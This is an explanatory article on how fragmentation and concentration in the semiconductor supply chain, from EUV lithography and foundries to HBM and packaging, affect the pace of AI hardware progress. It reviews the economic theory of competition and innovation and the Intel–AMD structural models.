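# Fragmentation of the semiconductor industry and its effect on the rate of AI hardware progress

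## How AI chips are supplied, and what fragmentation means

The semiconductor industry designs and manufactures chips, the pieces of silicon whose circuits store data and do a computer's arithmetic. Its products include AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Producing an accelerator takes a chain of specialised firms, and the number of firms varies widely from step to step. One Dutch company builds every machine for the most demanding printing step, while a growing number of companies design accelerators. American export controls have cut China off from much of this chain, and China is building its own.

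Fragmentation means that chip supply is divided among more firms, more incompatible designs or separate national supply chains. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms or countries hold most of the supply at one step of production. Either could speed up or slow AI hardware progress. Rivals may push one another to improve faster, but they may also repeat each other's research, keep what they learn to themselves and divide the sales that pay for new factories.

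### One accelerator, step by step

Nvidia's Rubin is a convenient example because the company began shipping it in volume in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Nvidia's engineers start with design software, which lays out and checks circuits of billions of transistors. The main vendors are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The economist Piyush Akimitsu, who measured concentration along the whole AI supply chain, puts the top three vendors' share at 74 percent (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The concentration figures below come from the same source.

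Nvidia's role is largely limited to designing chips. It is fabless, meaning it owns no chip factory, and its February 2026 annual report describes outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing. The report also names its design rivals, which include AMD, Intel and Huawei, which sell accelerators, and cloud companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Baidu, which have teams designing their own.

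The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips. Rubin's foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. A fabrication plant builds the circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, using a lithography machine to project each layer's pattern with light. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Nvidia's supply announcement of November 17, 2026 lists TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes for the Rubin generation. Each number names a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. These numbers once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip, but they no longer correspond to any physical distance, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026).

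An accelerator also needs memory that supplies data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips with wires running vertically through it. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks, according to the South Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all HBM. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip. It was also perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

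Packaging joins an AI chip's processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin base with dense wiring that carries data between them faster than a circuit board could. Virtually all high-end accelerators use CoWoS, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip components. TSMC has been unable to meet demand since 2023, according to TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market-research firm, and customers have taken orders to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and to Intel, which has a competing method, EMIB. To speed up the expansion of packaging capacity, Nvidia has made agreements with Amkor that total nearly $3 billion and include prepayments for new capacity in Arizona and South Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Expands Partnerships to Boost AI Infrastructure Production*.

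Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then assemble racks of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, and cloud companies rent out the computing time. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps. A second packaging supplier can therefore raise output substantially when packaging is scarce, but hardly at all when memory is.

### Three ways for supply to divide

The simplest kind of fragmentation is more firms competing at one step of the supply chain, as has happened recently in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung's share of HBM sales rose from 15 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 33 percent a year later, while the share of SK Hynix, the leader, fell from 64 to 50 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Nvidia buys memory from all three HBM makers, so programmers who use its accelerators don't need to care which company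 made the memory.

The design of the accelerator matters because software written for one design may not work on another. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's development platform, do not run on a Google TPU unless somebody adapts them or maintains a layer of software that hides the difference. By Nvidia's own count, more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and its other tools. Unlike a new memory supplier, a new accelerator design therefore divides software work as well as sales.

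Trade restrictions have partly split the supply of AI chips into separate national chains. Huawei has had its Ascend accelerators made through a separate chain since American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI puts Ascend at roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Nvidia described itself as effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market in January 2026, yet it shipped $2.4 billion of its older Hopper products there in the quarter to October, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). That was about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue. The combined share of world foundry sales held by China's three largest foundries fell from about 9.7 percent in 2022 to 8.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* by the Taiwanese news site UDN. Those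 sales are mostly of older kinds of chip, so little can be inferred from them about Ascend.

A single event can involve more than one kind of fragmentation. Google's TPU added a competing designer and an incompatible design, but not a national supply chain, because TSMC makes it. Huawei's Ascend chips added all three at once, so any explanation of how quickly or slowly they improve has to separate three possible causes.

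The split between designers and foundries is a different kind of fragmentation, which economists call vertical specialisation. It divides the work into stages but doesn't determine how many firms compete at each one. In 1987, TSMC introduced the foundry that makes only other companies' chips. Paolo Gargini, a former Intel engineer who led the industry's technology roadmap, recalled in Communications of the ACM that before then, a designer with a new idea had to pay for a dedicated factory to try it. Foundries removed that barrier, so specialisation encourages more firms and more designs. It also lets one factory owner pool orders from many designers, which favours a very large foundry. And it makes a national supply chain harder to build, because a country must reproduce every stage.

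The supply of AI chips can concentrate at one step while it fragments at another. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's share of foundry sales rose from 62 to 72.5 percent, while Samsung's fell from 11.5 to 5.9 percent. (TrendForce compiled both sets of figures; the earlier ones appear in Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2*, the later in TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).) Chip design has become less concentrated. Google now sells TPU systems to outside customers and Microsoft has its own AI processor, although both still buy Nvidia's Rubin systems, and Nvidia's chips made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. The new designers mostly send their orders to TSMC, so fragmentation in design has helped to concentrate fabrication.

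### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms at a step:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with three equal firms scores about 3,333. If one of the three grows to 80 percent and the others shrink to 10 percent each, the index rises to 6,600, because squaring gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

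| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI (Akimitsu, July 2026) | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 1,410 | 7.1 |

The lithography figure needs no survey because there is only one maker. The other figures rely on estimates from firms that sell market-share data, and some are more reliable than others. For memory, Counterpoint Research's shares for the last quarter of 2025 were 57, 22 and 21 percent, which give exactly 4,174. Its shares for the second quarter of 2026 give about 3,900, so memory supply has become somewhat less concentrated than the table shows.

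The packaging figure of 8,100 is less certain, because it is the square of an estimate that TSMC does 90 percent of the work, and TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, forecast that 28 percent of capacity of this type in 2026 would be "CoWoS-like", its term for the equivalents that companies such as Amkor and SJ Semiconductor offer. That would leave TSMC with 72 percent and put the index between about 5,200 and 6,000, depending on how the rest divides. Some of the gap arises because the two estimates count different things. DIGITIMES also expected only around 8 percent of high-end accelerators to use the equivalents in 2025, which fits the 90 percent estimate for TSMC quite well. Its forecast was also wrong in at least one respect, since it considered a shortage in 2026 unlikely. I think 8,100 fairly describes accelerators in 2025 but is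 probably too high for capacity today.

How concentrated the supply appears also depends on how broadly the market is defined. *Worldwide Semiconductor Advanced Packaging Market Forecast and Analysis, 2025–2029* forecast that specialist packaging companies would have about 59 percent of the market for all advanced packaging, including packaging for phones, in 2025, and that the group containing TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have 39 percent. Akimitsu argues that the steps he examines have few or no substitutes, so the market should be defined narrowly. This is hard to dispute for EUV machines but is becoming less true for packaging. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) reported that TSMC's CoWoS lines were fully booked in August 2026 and that some orders were moving to Intel's plants in Malaysia.

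A high HHI does not prove that competition is weak, even if it is accurate and the market is well defined. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who argues that a firm can win a large share because it is better or cheaper, in which case the high index is a result of competition. TSMC's rise since 2024 may well be an example. The index also doesn't measure how much a monopoly costs the buyer. If an input makes up 1 percent of a chip's cost, a 10 percent rise in its price adds only about 0.1 percent to the total, so the danger is that supply stops altogether.

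### The shrinking group at the leading edge

Fabrication used to be less concentrated. Into the 1990s, a manufacturer could mostly keep up by following known rules for shrinking transistors, and each shrink made them cheaper and faster. Then parts of the transistor became only a few atoms thick and began to leak current. From the early 2000s, each new node needed new materials and structures as well as more expensive factories. Gargini said a company probably needed revenue of $30 billion a year or more to stay competitive.

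AMD and IBM left chip manufacturing by selling their factories. AMD's became GlobalFoundries in 2009, and IBM's joined them in 2015. In August 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process, months after it had once planned to begin early production. That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the leading-edge manufacturers.

The same three companies, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, remain in late 2026. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter, ahead of TSMC, whose first 2 nm device was due in the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). That lead matters less than it seems to, both because each company chooses its own node names and because Samsung was still trying to raise its 2 nm yield, the proportion of chips that work, in the second quarter, as Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* notes. TSMC makes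 nearly all the world's accelerators, whoever designs them, so a company that needs them in volume has little choice of manufacturer.

After GlobalFoundries' exit, Willy Shih of Harvard Business School asked whether less competition would mean less effort to push the frontier. Gargini did not think so. He considered two manufacturers sufficient and three great, and he saw little that GlobalFoundries had been doing that the others could not. Both men were discussing the number of firms able to make the most advanced chips, and neither addressed how orders were divided among them. The number of firms has since held steady, but their shares of orders have changed.

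### Research sharing, cost and pace

Fragmentation could affect three outcomes. One is research sharing, which includes both early research that rivals fund together and spillovers, where one firm uses knowledge that another gained. The industry roadmap of the 1990s was a form of deliberate sharing. It set out what manufacturers, equipment makers and academic researchers had to achieve for the next nodes to arrive on time. Researchers can count joint projects and the money in them. Spillovers are harder to measure because they can't be observed directly, so economists infer them from patents that cite other firms' patents, or from one firm's costs falling as another's output grows.

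Cost has several measures, and they can disagree. Engineers follow the cost per transistor, which stopped falling in line with the old trend around 2012, as the Stanford Emerging Technology Review shows. Economists estimate a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. For a buyer of AI hardware the most useful figure is price-performance, the computation a chip delivers per dollar:

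price-performance = operations per second ÷ purchase price in dollars

Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 nevertheless delivers seventeen times the computation per dollar. Epoch AI's general trend is slower, with computation per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years, or growing about fivefold in six years. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which chips are compared. It also depends on the number format, because halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed.

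Price also differs from manufacturing cost. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for production, was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026. That margin also pays for research, on which Nvidia had spent over $76.7 billion between its founding and early 2026. If a strong rival forced the margin down to 50 percent, the same chips would sell for about half as much, and price-performance would double without any technical improvement. Launch prices also don't reflect shortages. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips in 2026 agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, so a dollar bought them less computation than before, even though the chips were older.

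Pace is how fast the hardware itself improves. The usual measures are the yearly growth in performance per chip, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.6-fold since 2015, and the time between chip generations or process nodes. Pace is easy to confuse with growth in supply. The AI computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, much faster than individual chips have improved, because companies are also making many more chips. A new Amkor packaging plant adds to that capacity even if the accelerators it packages are no better than last year's.

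## What economic theory predicts

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether an industry with a few large firms improves its products faster than one with many rivals. They start from different assumptions about who can invent, how certain success is and how easily others can copy an invention, so the answer for the chip industry depends on which assumptions fit that industry. Most of the theory concerns the number of firms competing at a single step of the supply chain.

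### Large firms and the money for research

*Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (Schumpeter, 1950) makes the classic case for large firms with market power. Schumpeter thought price competition between sellers of the same product mattered far less than competition from new products and methods. Such innovation makes long-term investment risky, because a firm can't know what its rivals will have invented by the time its new plant opens. He argued that firms therefore need some protection, such as patents, secrecy, long contracts signed in advance, or prices high enough to pay off the plant quickly. He compared these protections to brakes, which let a driver go faster. He also thought unusually high profits were useful because they attract money to untried ideas. As evidence, he noted that the consumer goods that had improved most since the 1890s came mainly from large companies.

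Leading-edge chip factories fit this account well. One costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, and TSMC has spent roughly 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on plant and equipment since 2009, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*. Its publisher, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), is an American think tank that considers the industry's concentration efficient. A manufacturer has to commit this money years before it knows how many chips customers will want. Accelerator design fits the account less well. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) points out that small firms can now raise research money from venture capitalists, which weakens the argument that only large firms can afford research. A start-up can use such money to design an accelerator and have TSMC manufacture it.

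Schumpeter thought a lone seller would usually behave much like a competitive one as long as another firm might displace it, so he was not defending secure monopolies. He also accepted that a cartel covering every industry might stop progress altogether.

### The monopolist's smaller gain

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked how much an invention adds to its inventor's profits. He compared two industries with the same customers and the same invention, a cheaper way to make an existing product. In one, a monopolist is the only firm able to invent. In the other, many firms compete, and an inventor licenses the method to them for a royalty on each unit.

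Suppose customers buy 100 − p units when the price is p, and the invention cuts the cost of a unit from 60 to 50. The competing firms were selling 40 units at 60, so the inventor can charge them a royalty of 10 a unit and collect 400. The monopolist was selling 20 units at 80 and earning 400. With the new method, its most profitable price is 75, at which it sells 25 units and earns 625. It gains only 225, partly because it applies the saving to fewer units.

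The other reason is easier to see with a larger invention. If the cost fell to 10, the best price in either industry would be 55, below the old cost, and the invention would earn a profit of 2,025. The monopolist would lose the 400 it was already making, so it would gain only 1,625. Economists call this loss the replacement effect. Arrow proved that the monopolist always gains less, and that the gap is proportionally widest for small improvements.

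Arrow's proof covers cheaper ways of making the same product, and Gilbert (2006) warns in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that it doesn't fully extend to new products. A monopolist can keep selling an old product beside the new one and charge different customers different prices, which a newcomer with a single product can't do. Nvidia, for instance, still sells Hopper chips beside Rubin. Arrow also used "monopoly" narrowly, to mean an industry that new inventors cannot enter. ASML comes close to being such a monopoly in EUV machines, but Nvidia does not, despite its large market share.

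### What a threat of entry changes

Take an incumbent that earns 100 from its present chip and would earn 150 with a new one. If an entrant sells the new chip instead, the entrant earns 80 and the incumbent's profit falls to 40. The value of the new chip to each firm is then:

incumbent, with no entrant in sight: 150 − 100 = 50

entrant: 80 − 0 = 80

incumbent, if the entrant will otherwise sell the chip: 150 − 40 = 110

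As Arrow argued, an incumbent that faces no threat of entry has less reason than the entrant to pay for the research. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the threat reverses this, because the incumbent would then be protecting profits it would otherwise lose. Their argument depends on the incumbent earning more alone (150) than the two firms would earn in total if they competed (80 + 40 = 120). This is usual when they sell to the same customers, because competition lowers prices. If the entrant could earn 120, perhaps by reaching buyers the incumbent couldn't serve, the incumbent's 110 would no longer be enough to outbid it.

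In their model, the firm that spends the most is certain to win the patent, and the patent blocks every other way into the market. Neither assumption holds for chips. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, treated success as uncertain and found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger. The example gives a rough idea of why. If the entrant has a probability q of succeeding, an incumbent without the new chip can expect 100 − 60q, so the chip is worth 50 + 60q to it. That exceeds the entrant's 80 only when q is above one half. An incumbent that expects its rivals to fail is therefore close to Arrow's case. Reinganum's result isn't general either. Gilbert notes that an incumbent may invest more than twice as much as a challenger when the old product remains a close substitute for the new.

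Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, raised a different objection. If firms can sell patents, an entrant that is better at research will always win the race, because it can sell the result to the incumbent. In the example, the entrant and the incumbent would both gain from a sale at any price between 80 and 110. The firm with the lowest research costs then does the research, but the monopoly survives.

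An incumbent may also use research to keep a technology off the market. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) describe how a monopolist may patent an invention and then neither use nor license it, if the patent costs less than the profit it protects. In that case, more research spending doesn't guarantee better hardware. But where the new chip is worth selling, as in the example, a credible entrant makes the incumbent willing to spend 110 instead of 50. This holds even if the entrant never sells a chip, in which case a concentration index would show no change.

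### Level rivals and distant ones

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued in *Competition and Innovation* that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U.

Fiercer competition encourages firms that are level with their rivals to move ahead, but discourages laggards from catching up. Suppose a firm one step ahead of its only rival earns 100 and the rival earns nothing. If two level firms compete gently, each earns 40, so moving ahead is worth 60 to a level firm and catching up is worth 40 to a laggard. If level firms compete fiercely and earn only 10 each, moving ahead is worth 90, but catching up is worth only 10.

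In the model, a firm chooses how hard to research, which sets its chance of advancing one step in a given period. The efforts of a level firm (n₀) and a laggard (n₋₁) are:

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

Here π is the leader's profit and h is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying alone. The intensity of competition, Δ, runs from ½, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they compete away all their profit. A higher Δ raises n₀, which in turn lowers n₋₁.

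The curve turns down because competition also changes how many industries have level firms. Level firms have little reason to try to pull ahead when competition is weak, so many industries stay level, and more competition would speed up their innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up. Most industries then consist of a leader and a laggard, and more competition slows their innovation.

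Aghion and colleagues tested this with data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked where margins were about 5 percent of sales after the cost of capital. Because innovation can itself change margins, they also used changes in competition caused by reforms such as the privatisations of the 1980s and the European single market. The curve had the same shape, and it was steeper in industries whose firms had more similar levels of technology.

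When the researchers measured innovation by R&D spending instead of patents, they found a similar shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. Patents are also an imperfect measure. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) points out that firms sometimes take them out mainly to protect a market position. The model also assumes that a laggard automatically copies the leader's previous step whenever the leader advances. In the model, a leader therefore can never extend its lead and does no research, which is plainly untrue of TSMC or Nvidia. An earlier version by some of the same economists allowed larger gaps, but they could not prove an inverted U from it.

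The British curve is also an unreliable guide to AI chips. Nvidia's gross margin isn't the same measure, because it leaves out research and capital costs, but its margin after those costs is still far above 5 percent. Taken literally, the curve implies that more competition would increase innovation at a margin that high. But Nvidia is also far from the peak, and data from British industries with ordinary margins provide little evidence about a firm with such high ones.

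### Duplicated spending and independent attempts

Rival firms often duplicate each other's research, which raises total spending but gives the industry more chances to succeed. Suppose an attempt at a new process node costs $20 billion and succeeds half the time. Four firms trying independently would spend $80 billion instead of one firm's $20 billion, but the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 50 percent to about 94 percent (1 − 0.5⁴).

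This assumes that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. Leading-edge manufacturers all depend on ASML's EUV machines, so a problem there could delay all of them. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a machine they all need isn't ready, and that each attempt succeeds two times in three if it is. A single attempt still has a 50 percent chance, but extra attempts help much less:

| Attempts | Total spending | Chance of at least one success, unrelated failures | Chance with a shared machine |
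|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | $40 billion | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | $60 billion | 88% | 72% |
| 4 | $80 billion | 94% | 74% |

Adding manufacturers gives little protection against a fault in something they all buy. When they all depend on the same machine, the third and fourth attempts cost $40 billion and raise the chance that at least one succeeds by about 7 percentage points, compared with 19 when failures are unrelated.

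A national split can also make attempts at a new node more independent, because China's separate supply chain may fail for different reasons from the one built around ASML. But if the winner can't sell across the border, buyers benefit only from the attempts on their own side. Four unrelated attempts divided evenly between two closed blocs still cost $80 billion in total, but each bloc has only a 75 percent chance of getting the new node.

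One firm could in principle pay for several attempts. If the profits in the earlier example are in billions of dollars, an unthreatened incumbent gains $50 billion from success. A first attempt is worth $25 billion to it on average, which covers the $20 billion cost, but a second adds only $12.5 billion. An incumbent that would otherwise lose its market to an entrant gains $110 billion from success and would pay for two attempts. Concentration therefore tends to reduce both waste and variety. Bennato and colleagues cite a model by Igor Letina in which mergers have both effects.

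Arrow recommended starting with many different lines of research and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. This is easier when each attempt is cheap. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation described how the US military gave up a similar approach. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the Army Air Corps flew them and gave the winner a production contract. Once developing an aircraft or missile cost $500 million to $2 billion, the Air Force usually chose from drawings instead. Hitch thought it was hard to choose wisely that early, and competition ended once the choice was made. Chip factories pose much the same problem and cost even more.

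### Knowledge that leaks to rivals

Spillovers reduce duplication, because firms can build on one another's results, but they also reduce the reward for getting those results. Suppose a research project costs 50, adds 40 to the profits of the firm that does it, and adds 15 to the profits of each of three rivals that learn from it. The four firms gain 85 between them, yet none would pay for the project alone. If the four merged, the combined company would pay for it, and four separate companies might do so if they split the cost. This is the argument for pre-competitive research, which rivals fund together at an early stage.

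Selling the knowledge is only a partial solution. Arrow observed that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Employees also take what they know to new jobs, and a product on sale reveals something about how it works. Arrow expected basic research to suffer most, because it is useful mainly as a starting point for other people's research.

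Mergers don't necessarily fix this, because a firm's research can also take customers from its rivals. If the firm merges with a rival, the rival's lost sales become its own, so it has less reason to do the research. Federico, Langus and Valletti, whose work Bennato and colleagues review, found in simulations that a merger probably reduces innovation if it brings no cost savings or spillovers. Denicolò and Polo showed that a merger can instead increase innovation if it avoids enough duplicated research.

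Copying may speed up innovation in an industry. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, competition spurs rivals to innovate most when their technology is at a similar level. Easier copying keeps them closer together, which raises the peak rate of innovation.

### The facts about chips that matter

The predicted effect of fragmentation depends first on the kind of improvement. Gilbert surveyed the evidence and found modest support for the view that large firms gain more from better production methods, since they apply each saving to more units. He found little evidence that concentration encourages new products. Progress in fabrication comes largely from better production methods, while accelerator design is largely the development of new products, so theory supports having a few large foundries more than it supports having one dominant designer.

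The incentive to innovate also depends on how easily customers can switch suppliers. Shapiro argues that firms innovate when a better product would win them profitable sales and they can keep enough of the benefit. ICLE describes each process node as a new race that can overturn the previous order, and TSMC did pull ahead when Intel had trouble with its 10 nm process, which is also an example of independent attempts paying off. But TSMC's recent gains, despite its rivals' head start at 2 nm, suggest that being early is not enough to win orders. Many accelerator customers stay with Nvidia because their software is written for CUDA. A cloud company with its own programmers can move work to its own chips more easily, which makes it a credible entrant. Nvidia could lose a great deal of profit to such companies, so their efforts probably give it more reason to improve, even while they sell few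 chips to outsiders.

Distance from the leader matters most for China. A chipmaker several years behind has little to gain from catching up partway if customers can buy the leader's product instead. Trade restrictions remove that choice, so Huawei can win Chinese customers with a worse chip than Nvidia's. Nvidia, meanwhile, has to spread its research costs over fewer sales.

A monopolist that sells durable products has to compete with the ones it has already sold, which gives it a reason to keep improving. This applies to ASML, which otherwise looks most like Arrow's secure monopolist, with little reason to hurry. Its machines last for years, and a chipmaker that already owns one will buy another only to expand or to get something better. Accelerators are durable too. The models above leave out durability, which matters a good deal for Intel and AMD.

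## Estimated models of rivalry: processors and disk drives

Intel and AMD have sold competing processors for personal computers for decades, so nobody has seen how quickly Intel's chips would have improved without AMD. Economists can estimate this with a structural model, a set of equations for how firms set prices and research budgets and how customers decide what to buy. They choose the unknown values in the equations, such as how much customers will pay for speed, so that the simulated market resembles the real one. They then remove a firm, work out how the remaining firm and its customers would behave, and run the simulation again. This second simulation, called a counterfactual, estimates how the market would have developed without that firm.

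Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, applied this method to PC processors. They found that without AMD, quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster, but higher prices would have left customers $12 billion a year worse off.

### Competing with chips already sold

The data cover 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD sold about 95 percent of PC processors. Goettler and Gordon measured quality with speed tests, which track improvement more directly than patents do. They combined the results with prices, production costs, market shares, research budgets and surveys of which processors households already owned.

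Processors hardly wear out, so Intel was competing with its own past sales as well as with AMD. In 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases replaced an older computer. In the estimates, a customer would pay about $51 extra for a processor that was 20 percent faster and would stay in use for four years, but the trouble of changing computers was equivalent to a cost of $48. A 20 percent improvement was therefore worth only about $3 to someone with a recent chip. Five such improvements, which make a chip about 2.5 times as fast, were worth about $207, close to the average price of an Intel processor. If Intel had stopped improving its chips, most of its customers would have had little reason to buy another.

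In the model, each firm sells one chip and sets its price and research budget every quarter. Research either makes the chip 20 percent faster or achieves nothing. For the firm with the fastest chip, the chance of success is:

chance of success = ax ÷ (1 + ax)

Here x is research spending in millions of dollars and a measures how productive the research is. Intel's estimated a is 0.001, so spending $1 billion a quarter gives it a 50 percent chance and $2 billion a 67 percent chance. A firm that has fallen behind gets more from each research dollar because it can learn from the leader. This helps explain how AMD sometimes had the faster chip with about one-fourth of Intel's research budget.

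Goettler and Gordon adjusted seven unknown values until the simulated market matched 15 features of the real one as closely as possible. The simulation matches the pace of improvement well but prices less well. AMD's chips cost $123 on average in the simulation and $100 in reality. A statistical test rejects the model, as is common for models simple enough to solve.

### Intel without AMD

To model the market without AMD, Goettler and Gordon kept their estimates of customers' tastes and Intel's costs, and solved for the prices and research budgets that would earn Intel the most as the only seller. They simulated 10,000 such markets for 300 quarters each, and did the same for several other hypothetical markets, including one where Intel faced a copy of itself and one where a planner chose what was best for firms and customers combined.

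| Simulated market | Average price (2000 dollars) | Research spending per quarter | Quarters in which the best chip improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $194 | $830 million | 59.9% |
| Intel and an identical rival | $147 | $652 million | 50.1% |
| Intel alone | $297 | $1,672 million | 62.4% |
| Planner | $44 | $6,672 million | 86.9% |

The 4.2 percent is the increase from 59.9 to 62.4. Over ten years it adds up to one extra step, so Intel's best chip would be about 20 percent faster without AMD in the market. This gain is small for a period in which speed doubled roughly every seven quarters, and small compared with the gap between either market's result and the planner's.

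Without AMD, Intel does more research because it can charge more for each upgrade. Customers respond by waiting longer to upgrade, on average until a new chip is about five times as fast as their old one, compared with 3.6 times when AMD is present. They lose more from the higher prices than they gain from the faster improvement, which accounts for the $12 billion a year. The loss is proportionally smaller over longer periods because the benefits of faster improvement compound. Customers are 7.1 percent better off with AMD than without it over 48 quarters, and 4.2 percent better off over 300 quarters (the match with the other 4.2 percent is a coincidence).

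In the model, Intel and AMD together spend half as much on research as Intel would alone, yet they innovate almost as fast. Each extra dollar raises a firm's chance of success by less than the one before, so splitting the money between two attempts can achieve more than putting it all into one. AMD's research was also more productive per dollar, by the model's estimate. The duplicated work that theorists worry about does not appear to have been very wasteful here.

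In 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle claims that it had unfairly kept AMD from customers, for example by rewarding PC makers that used only Intel chips. Goettler and Gordon simulated such exclusion by closing part of the market to AMD. Innovation was fastest when AMD was shut out of half the market, 4.8 percent faster than when AMD competed everywhere. Customers did best when AMD was shut out of 40 percent, because faster improvement slightly outweighed higher prices. Those gains were small and turned into losses as the closed part grew. They only weakly support Intel's alleged conduct, because the simulation assigns customers to the closed part at random each quarter and has Intel charge everyone the same price.

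### When a rival does speed up improvement

With different values, the same equations can imply that two competing firms innovate faster than a monopolist, for example when there are enough first-time buyers. These buyers own no earlier chip, so a monopolist can sell to them without improving its product, while competing firms still have to beat each other.

Whether competition speeds up innovation also depends on customers' preferences. As customers care more about speed and less about price, two competing firms increase their innovation more than a monopolist does, and beyond some point they innovate faster than the monopolist. The estimated preferences of PC buyers were far from that point.

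In the simulation with two identical firms, competition weakens when spillovers are either strong or absent. Strong spillovers let a laggard catch up easily, so losing the lead does a firm little harm and neither firm tries hard to win or keep it. Without spillovers, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader then puts less effort into research. When spillovers are about 40 percent of the estimated strength, the two firms innovate 11 percent faster than a monopolist. Unlike the leader in the model by Aghion and colleagues, the leader here keeps doing research, to improve on both its rival's chips and its own older ones.

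The main result depends on processors being durable. When Goettler and Gordon had the firms in their model set prices without considering that a sale today reduces demand later, Intel and AMD together innovated slightly faster than Intel alone, so an economist who ignored durability would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data.

Goettler and Gordon (2014), in *Competition and product innovation in dynamic oligopoly*, studied nondurable goods in a market that firms can enter and leave. Innovation first rose and then fell as products became closer substitutes, because laggards eventually gave up and the leader faced less of a threat. This decline mostly disappeared if one entrant in ten started level with the leader. Making entry cheaper had little effect by itself, so the effect of entry depended on how good the entrants were when they arrived.

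The summary of this article on Goettler and Gordon's web page is wrong. It describes an estimated model of the processor market from 1993 to 2004 in which AMD substantially increased Intel's pace of innovation. The article is theoretical, uses values chosen for illustration, and does not overturn the 2011 result.

### Intel and AMD after the data end

AMD's Bulldozer processors of 2011 were disappointing, and for several years Intel had little competition for fast PC chips. Intel's progress slowed, although by the 2011 estimates it should have improved slightly faster than before. It planned to introduce its 10 nm process in 2016 but did not mass-produce chips with it until 2019. Its mainstream desktop processors had no more than four cores, or separate processing units, from 2007 to 2017.

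AMD became competitive again in March 2017 with Ryzen, a line of desktop processors with up to eight cores. GlobalFoundries made the first ones, and in 2019 AMD moved its leading designs to TSMC's 7 nm process, which put it ahead of Intel in manufacturing as well. Intel raised the maximum core count of its mainstream desktop processors to six in October 2017 and to eight a year later.

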